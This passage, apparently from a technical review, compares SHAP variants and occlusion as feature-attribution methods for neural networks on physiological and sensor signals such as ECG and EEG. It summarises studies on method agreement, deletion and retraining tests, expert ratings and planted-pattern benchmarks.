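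Arends and colleagues compared twelve attribution methods, including DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Shapley value sampling but not occlusion. They smoothed each map and calculated the Pearson correlations between the maps over all time steps and leads. Methods from different families, such as plain gradients and methods that use a baseline, had low correlations throughout. Within the baseline family, the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. The highest was between GradientSHAP and a version of Integrated Gradients that adds noise to the input, which average gradients in nearly the same way. The lowest involved DeepSHAP, which they suspect may be less stable or less suited to ECGs than the other methods in that family.

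DeepSHAP's attributions also differed from those of Integrated Gradients in the depression study. Some of DeepSHAP's disagreement with occlusion may therefore come from its approximations rather than from the difference between Shapley values and single removals.

Retraining changes the maps too. For most methods, maps from networks that differed only in their random starting weights correlated at 0.41 to 0.65 on average. The lowest average was 0.29, for Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, and the highest was 0.82, for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Even for normal rhythm, where Arends and colleagues expected only a few relevant segments, the average over all methods was 0.57.

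This variation isn't necessarily error, because networks with different starting weights can reach the same accuracy by using different parts of the heartbeat, and a faithful map should then change. But a correlation of only 0.5 between a SHAP map of one network and an occlusion map of another could be due entirely to retraining. A comparison of methods needs the same trained network for both maps, and preferably several networks to show that the gap persists.

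Median beats contain no repeated evidence, so methods that treat redundancy differently might diverge more on full ten-second recordings.

### KernelSHAP on single samples

The gap between SHAP variants is especially large when KernelSHAP scores every sample separately. Kelly and Blake (2026), in *Quantifying Explainable AI-introduced signal noise on ECG data with Spectral Entropy*, trained a 17-layer convolutional network to recognise 17 heart rhythms and explained its predictions for 1,000 ECGs of 3,600 samples each. They measured the spectral entropy of each attribution map, which is how evenly the map's power is spread across frequencies. It is higher for maps that resemble noise.

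| Map | Average spectral entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 9.04 |
| GradientSHAP | 9.16 |
| KernelSHAP | 10.21 |
| Random noise of the same length (calculated) | About 10.2 |

By this measure, the KernelSHAP maps were indistinguishable from random noise. They also varied little from one ECG to the next (standard deviation 0.04). In a recording with one premature beat, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT had their highest peaks at that beat, along with some spurious peaks, while KernelSHAP produced near-random values throughout.

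Kelly and Blake conclude that KernelSHAP is a poor choice for ECGs, but they ran every tool with its default settings. With those settings, KernelSHAP samples far too few coalitions to estimate 3,600 separate scores, as it probably did in the benchmark by Turbé and colleagues.

Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, found a similar contrast. They used GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP to explain a convolutional network that separates normal from abnormal ECGs. GradientSHAP used 150 normal recordings as its reference, and KernelSHAP had 100 evaluations per recording, fewer than the number of values it had to score. On 20 recordings, the rank correlation with cardiologists' marks was 0.17 for GradientSHAP and below 0.01 for KernelSHAP. The difference shows that the two SHAP maps of the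 same network were not interchangeable, although cardiologists' marks don't show what the network uses.

### Sleep, vibration, spectral and seismic signals

Two methods can agree on which channels matter but disagree on which moments matter. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) examined a network that detects arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings of breathing, muscle and brain activity. They explained one randomly chosen arousal with GradientSHAP and with DeepLIFT, the method from which DeepSHAP derives, using the same baselines for both. The two methods ranked the channels almost identically (Spearman correlation 0.93).

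Within most channels, however, the scores over time were only weakly correlated, and the highest correlation, for abdominal breathing, was moderate. DeepLIFT ranked the pulse channel second in importance over the whole dataset, but that was the channel where its scores over time matched GradientSHAP's least. Kraft and colleagues note that one event is not enough to tell whether this is typical. The depression study averaged over time, so it could have missed this kind of disagreement.

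The table sets out the measured agreement. Only the comparison on depression pairs a SHAP variant with occlusion.

| Study | Signal | SHAP variant | Compared with | Baselines | Units scored | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Šarčević and Frid | EEG | DeepSHAP | Occlusion | 40 training segments; zeros | Single samples; 50-sample windows | Tau 0.36–0.44 over electrodes |
| Arends and colleagues | ECG, median beat | DeepSHAP | Other baseline methods | Set separately for each method | Single samples | Pearson as low as 0.34 |
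| Arends and colleagues | ECG, median beat | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients with noise | Set separately for each method | Single samples | Pearson 0.96 |
| Kraft and colleagues | Sleep recording | GradientSHAP | DeepLIFT | The same for both | Single samples | Spearman 0.93 over channels, mostly weak over time |

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, use a cleaner design to explain networks that diagnose machine faults from vibration signals. They replace one patch of the input with the same background data that SHAP uses, which amounts to occlusion with a background set. They also restore one patch to an input that otherwise consists of background data. SHEP uses both results to approximate SHAP.

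Chen and colleagues approximate a patch's Shapley value by averaging its full and pure effects, and they judge the approximation reliable based on cosine similarity. The average equals the Shapley value when patches interact only in pairs. Because the approximation uses both effects, its accuracy does not show that the effect of removing a patch would come as close by itself. They also divide the signal's frequency content into patches, because a map over time mainly marks the moments of impact and often doesn't reveal the fault.

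The evidence on Raman spectra, which show how molecules scatter laser light, comes from separate studies. *SpecReX* (2025) lists an occlusion study of colorectal cancer and two SHAP studies, one of thyroid tissue and one of melanoma. These studies used different tissues and classifiers, so their rankings can't be compared.

*Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (2025) applies SHAP and Grad-CAM to PhaseNet, a network that finds the arrival times of the faster P waves and slower S waves of small earthquakes. SHAP attributed P-wave detections to vertical ground motion and S-wave detections to horizontal motion, as seismologists would expect. Although plausible, this result does not show whether occlusion would have given the same ranking.

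### Agreement as evidence

Researchers sometimes treat agreement between methods as a check on an explanation. *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics* (2026), on networks that analyse visible and near-infrared spectra, recommends looking for regions that different types of method all highlight. For SHAP, it also advises grouping wavelengths and checking the result against perturbation tests, because neighbouring wavelengths are strongly correlated.

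Combining methods into a consensus works only if the methods are different enough. A consensus of GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients with added noise counts nearly the same calculation twice. In the depression study, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and permutation importance had a tau of at least 0.87 with one another, so three of the five rankings in the consensus were almost the same. Different methods can also make the same mistake, as SHAP and occlusion do when a baseline of zeros hides the importance of a flat pause.

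Disagreement does not show that either map is wrong, as in the example of the two redundant beats. Testing the rankings against the network may not show which is better either, because the result can depend on how the test fills in deleted values. In the forecasting experiments of *TempShap*, Shapley scores did better than one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs when the test filled deleted values with averages. The same rankings did better in only 11 of 27 when it used values predicted from the rest of the signal.

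## Testing which ranking describes the network

When SHAP and occlusion rank the regions of a recording differently, researchers can test the rankings in four main ways. They can delete the highest-scored parts and see how the output changes, retrain the network without those parts, ask experts to assess the rankings, or plant a known pattern in artificial signals. Some of these tests favour one method regardless of how the network behaves.

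### Deletion tests

A basic version of the deletion tests that several of the studies above used works as follows.

1. Rank the regions by score.
2. Replace the top region, run the network and record the output.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue until a chosen share of the signal has gone.
4. Average the recorded outputs. A low average means that the ranking put influential regions near the top.

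The table shows the test applied to the two three-region networks used earlier to illustrate redundancy and synergy. Both networks output 0.8 for the intact recording.

| Example | Ranking | Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two beats | Occlusion | C, A, B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Two beats | SHAP | A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 |
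| Interval | Occlusion | A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Interval | SHAP | C, A, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

If the test uses the same regions, output and replacement values as the occlusion map, no ranking can beat occlusion after one removal, because occlusion ranks first the region whose removal lowers the output most. The effect of later removals depends on how regions act together, which occlusion doesn't measure, and over the whole curve SHAP does better in both examples. The curve contains one coalition of every size, and Shapley values also give every size equal weight, so a full curve tends to favor SHAP, while a test that stops after the first few regions tends to favor occlusion.

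Some faithfulness scores remove only one feature at a time. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines one for tables, images and text. It averages the change in output after removing each feature alone, weighted by the feature's attribution. Such a score largely measures agreement with occlusion. In the two-beat example, the occlusion map gets 0.20 and the SHAP map 0.05, because SHAP gives credit to beats that don't change the output when removed separately.

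### Using the same replacement values twice

Suppose one region of a signal carries no evidence, but replacing it with zeros creates a jump that lowers the logit by 1. An occlusion map made with zeros gives the region a score of 1. A deletion test that also uses zeros removes the region early, and the resulting fall in the logit improves the map's result. A SHAP map made with real background recordings may correctly rank the region low, yet do worse in the test.

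*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, from February 2025, allows a comparison between two replacement rules. The researchers trained a residual network and InceptionTime on each of four standard datasets: FordA and FordB (500 samples per signal, two classes), Wafer (152 samples, two classes) and ElectricDevices (96 samples, seven classes). They compared plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion on 300 test signals per class.

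The test replaced 2% of the samples at a time until it had replaced half of them, once starting with the highest-scored samples and once with the lowest-scored. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves of predicted probability. A positive score means that the highest-scored samples mattered more than the lowest-scored ones, and a negative score means the reverse. The table shows the scores for InceptionTime when the replacement values were Gaussian noise or zero, which is the average of these normalised signals.

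| Dataset | Zeros: occlusion | Zeros: GradientSHAP | Noise: occlusion | Noise: GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | 0.149 | 0.141 | −0.025 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.081 | 0.182 | −0.025 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.164 | −0.036 | 0.050 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.050 | −0.204 | 0.177 |

With zeros, occlusion won on all four datasets. With noise, it still won on the two Ford datasets but lost to GradientSHAP on the other two. The winners were the same for the residual network in all eight comparisons. If the occlusion maps also used zeros, the usual software default, part of occlusion's lead in the zero test could be circular. That would not explain its lead on the Ford data with noise. Because the comparison uses GradientSHAP rather than exact Shapley values, it can't show whether averaging over coalitions helps.

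Testing with replacement values other than those used to compute the map avoids this circularity, but the new values introduce their own artefacts. A ranking that scores best under several replacement rules is therefore better supported than one that scores best only under the rule that produced it.

### Scores that depend on the class

A deletion test can also fail for a whole class of signals. Suppose a network has learned that flat stretches indicate a healthy machine. Replacing samples in a healthy recording with zeros adds flat stretches, so the predicted probability of "healthy" stays high whichever samples the test replaces. Every map then gets a degradation score near zero, however good it is.

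The February 2025 study found this pattern on FordB with InceptionTime. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP scored well on signals of one class when the test replaced samples with local averages, but their scores for the other class clustered around zero. The researchers suspect that the network associates certain replacement values with a class.

To expose the effect, they subtracted half the difference between the two classes' average scores from the overall average. When the classes are equally large, this gives the lower of the two averages. On FordA with zeros, occlusion's score fell from 0.205 to −0.001 and GradientSHAP's from 0.149 to 0.000. Occlusion therefore averaged about 0.41 on one class and about zero on the other, so its apparent lead came entirely from one class.

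They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2 as replacement values. For occlusion on Wafer with InceptionTime, the adjusted score ranged from −0.42 with a constant of −1.5 to 0.06 with a constant of 1. A constant of 0.5 often worked best on the Ford data, but no value was best for every dataset and network. They recommend reporting scores for each class and testing single signals with several replacement rules that push predictions towards different classes. Without scores for each class, a hospital whose recordings are mostly normal would get an average that mainly describes how the network treats normal ECGs.

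### Deletion scores against a known answer

Four months later, the same group tested deletion scores on artificial signals in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). They generated 150 steps of random noise and added one pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend) at a random position. The two classes differed either in the pattern's amplitude (1 or 2) or in its length (30 or 60 steps), which gave eight datasets. Most of the networks classified over 90% of test signals correctly.

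Baer and colleagues compared plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion using a degradation score and a location score. They computed the degradation score with zeros or noise as replacement values. The location score measures how well high attributions coincide with the pattern, and is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one.

The location score was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for the other class in six. Across datasets and classes, the rank correlation between the two scores was between −0.18 and 0.291, so a good degradation score was almost no indication that a map had found the pattern.

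Occlusion located the patterns least well, although it had often done best in the deletion tests on recorded signals. Averaged over the eight datasets and both classes, its location score for InceptionTime was 0.28, compared with 0.37 for each gradient method. For the residual network, the averages were 0.16 for occlusion, 0.18 for Integrated Gradients and 0.23 for plain gradients.

It is unclear which measure is at fault. Baer and colleagues point out that a network can recognise a level shift from its edges alone, so a faithful map would leave most of the pattern blank and get a low location score. The known answer is also incomplete in the datasets where length separates the classes. Both classes contain the same wave, but the short version has no wave in the next 30 steps, and the known answer does not mark those steps. The study did not include SHAP, although Integrated Gradients is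 closely related to GradientSHAP.

### Other choices that change a deletion score

A deletion test damages the signal more when a map scores single samples than when it scores regions. Removing 10% of a 5,000-sample ECG as 500 isolated samples can create 1,000 jumps in the signal, while removing the same amount as five regions creates at most ten. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined this problem in images, using a random ranking as a control, and concludes that the output falls partly because information is lost and partly because isolated altered pixels look unnatural. A jagged GradientSHAP map could therefore score better than an occlusion map of the same network only because its deletions damage the signal more. Scoring both maps on the same regions removes this advantage.

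Tests also treat negative scores differently. Papadeas and colleagues used two families of measures. One ignores samples with zero or negative scores and draws replacements from a chosen distribution. The other ranks samples by absolute score and copies replacements from a signal of the opposite class. If a region lowers the logit by 2, the second may remove it early, which raises the output and makes the map look worse. Because SHAP and occlusion can give the same region different signs, the choice of test can determine which method scores better.

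Averages over many recordings can hide failures on individual ones. In an example from *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024), replacing the top 15% of samples in DeepSHAP's ranking lowered the predicted score by an average of 66% of its original value, but the score barely changed for two of the four signals shown. A small fall can mean that the map missed the evidence, or that the network's prediction for that signal is robust to moderate damage. Comparing SHAP and occlusion on the same recording removes the second explanation for any difference between them, since the signal is equally robust for both.

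A deletion test by Arends and colleagues on median-beat ECGs shows how the type of replacement can favour a family of methods. They replaced 1% of the samples at a time, up to 30%, with values interpolated from neighbouring samples plus a little noise, and measured the area under the ROC curve, which averaged above 0.95 before any replacement.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve after 30% removal |
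|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | About 0.50 |
| DeepSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input | About 0.65 |
| Most other methods | About 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Plain gradients did well here but worst in the February 2025 study. The added noise may partly explain the difference, because gradients describe the response to small changes. Ranking by absolute score may also have helped. DeepSHAP did well even though its maps had disagreed with those of related methods.

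They also replaced the weights of one trained network with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then change completely. The maps of all SHAP variants did, but those of SmoothGrad, plain gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive signals) kept some resemblance to the originals. The method that did best in the deletion test therefore did poorly in this one. This test favours neither SHAP nor occlusion, because both calculate their scores from the network's outputs. It can reveal a faulty implementation but can't show which of two working methods is better.

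### Retraining after removal

The most direct answer to the problem of unfamiliar inputs is to make them familiar. In the test known as remove and retrain, researchers follow these steps:

1. Compute a map for every recording in the training and test data.
2. Replace the highest-scored share, say 10%, of each recording.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered recordings and measure its accuracy.
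4. Repeat the process with randomly chosen samples. A good map should lower accuracy much more than random removal does.

Sarpong and Commey also describe the reverse, keep and retrain, which keeps only the highest-scored share of the input and checks whether a new network can still learn from it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced remove and retrain, reports that accuracy fell far more without retraining than with it. It attributes much of the fall in an ordinary deletion test to the alteration itself. Some of the difference could also arise because the new network learns to use evidence the old one ignored.

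The test's main weakness is that the retrained network can learn from inputs the original network ignored. Suppose two ECG leads carry the same sign of disease and the network uses only lead II. A faithful map marks lead II and gives the other lead nothing. When the researcher removes lead II and retrains, the new network learns the sign from the other lead and stays accurate, so the faithful map fails the test. A map that marks both leads would pass. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as an indicator of the key features in the dataset, not of a particular model.

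The test's design therefore favours conditional SHAP, which also credits informative inputs that the network ignores, over marginal SHAP and occlusion with a fixed baseline.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further bias in the remove-and-retrain test on three image datasets. Post-processing an attribution map without using the network or the data cannot add information about the network, yet it often improved the map's score. The improvement was correlated with blurriness. They saw the same pattern in a variant called remove and debias, which Arends and colleagues adapted for their deletion test. If the same holds for signals, an occlusion map with wide overlapping windows would have an advantage over a SHAP map that scores single samples.

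The replacement rule can also leak information about the class. *TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the highest-scored time points and sets the others to zero in both training and test signals. If the maps for one class usually keep the start of the signal and those for another class keep the end, a new network can tell the classes apart by where the zeros are, and would be accurate even if the kept samples contained no evidence of the class.

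Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing SHAP, occlusion and random removal at ten removal levels with five sets of starting weights takes 150 training runs. In their benchmark, Turbé and colleagues instead added random replacement to the original training. This takes less computation and tests the same network that is being explained, although that network may differ from one trained in the normal way.

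### Expert judgement

Experts can judge whether a heatmap marks the medically relevant part of a signal. Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, compared such judgements with a deletion-type test. Their residual network estimated intervals and amplitudes from ECGs, and medical experts rated heatmaps from nine methods, which did not include occlusion: plain gradients, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, GradientSHAP, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

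The experts' judgments differed considerably from the results of the deletion-type test. Some methods were clearly worse than others, but none was consistently the best. The best choice depended on which ECG measure the network estimated. Storås and colleagues recommend applying several methods.

Experts are well placed to judge maps for an interval or amplitude, because its definition fixes where on the ECG to look. But a network trained to estimate the length of an interval could rely partly on something correlated with it, such as heart rate, and an expert would then give a low rating to a map that correctly shows this shortcut. High expert ratings are therefore evidence that a map is plausible, but they are evidence that it is faithful only if separate evidence shows that the network uses the medical sign. Coverage of guideline regions, as Gumpfer and colleagues measured it, has the same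 limit.

Experts have even less basis for judging a heatmap when doctors cannot do the task themselves. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* describes physicians judging heatmaps from a network that infers a person's sex from an ECG. They could not name any waveform to which the network consistently reacted. Earlier work had pointed to the downslope of the main spike, but the heatmaps did not consistently mark it. The physicians' judgement cannot show whether the heatmaps were poor or the network uses features doctors don't know.

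Expert ratings don't depend on the formula of either SHAP or occlusion, but experts may still favour one method because of how its maps are presented. Beck and John found smooth maps easier to interpret than jagged ones, so a fair comparison would use the same regions and colours for both methods and leave out their names.

### Planted patterns and hand-built networks

Artificial signals give a reference that doesn't depend on experts. The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) adds a class-specific pattern to a background signal and records the pattern's position, so researchers can check whether high scores fall there. This position shows where the information is, but a network may need only some of that information.

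Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both belonged to the planted answer. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would leave the centre blank, so a test based on the planted positions would mark it as incomplete. Such tests therefore favour SHAP when the signal contains redundant copies, because SHAP spreads credit over copies that occlusion scores at zero. Favouring SHAP is right if the network responds to both copies, but SHAP has no real advantage if the network uses only one.

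Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by choosing the network's weights by hand. One of their networks, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, finds the most common colour in an image by detecting certain colours and counting their pixels. Every pixel of those colours counts equally, so the correct attribution follows from the construction. DeepSHAP marked the right pixels but gave some of them positive scores and others negative ones, even when they were close together and similar in colour. This error would have been hard to prove in a trained network.

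They also gave the network extra units that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design, to imitate a trained network's reaction to unfamiliar inputs. They found ordinary deletion tests unreliable with these units in place. A hand-built network can show that a method is wrong, but success on it does not prove that the method works on trained networks, which are usually less tidy.

### A test for SHAP and occlusion

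The same idea can distinguish SHAP from occlusion on signals. Suppose each recording has two leads, with a planted pattern A in one and B in the other. A filter that matches a pattern's shape returns 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise, and the later weights determine how the network combines the two results. The scores below are calculated exactly, using a baseline for which the filter returns 0.

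| How the network combines A and B | Output | Regions it uses | Occlusion (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pattern is enough | max(A, B) | Both | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| It reads only A | A | A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| It needs both patterns | max(0, A + B − 1) | Both | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Each pattern adds evidence | A + B | Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The recordings can be identical in all four cases, so the planted positions alone don't determine which row applies. Occlusion misses the regions the network uses only when either pattern is enough on its own. These results follow from arithmetic, so the experiment is useful for finding out what happens when the software approximates, the replacement values cause artefacts, or the network learns its own weights.

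1. Divide the signal into ten regions, so that SHAP can use all 1,024 coalitions. Give both methods the same regions, baseline and logit. Add a pattern that the network ignores as a check for false alarms.
2. Run exact Shapley values, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and occlusion on the four hand-built networks. Any difference between the exact values and an approximation is an error of the algorithm.
3. Add units that react to jumps, in the manner of Zhang and colleagues, and repeat with several baselines. This shows how far each method's scores move when only the artefacts change.
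4. Train ordinary networks on signals with the same planted patterns, using at least ten sets of starting weights. As in the simulated-ECG experiment described earlier, run each network on smooth versions of the test signals with A, B, both or neither to find out which patterns it uses.
5. Compare both maps of each network with that network's own answer.

The researcher must choose the question before seeing the results, because a test that removes one region at a time favours occlusion, while a search for every region the network uses favours SHAP when evidence is redundant. Another test uses the two additive fits described earlier to predict the output for every combination of intact regions. In the two-beat example, both fits have an average absolute error of 0.15, but the average squared error is 0.045 for SHAP and 0.09 for occlusion. So whether SHAP ranks above occlusion or ties with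 it depends on whether the researcher squares the errors, even with a fully known network and no artefacts.
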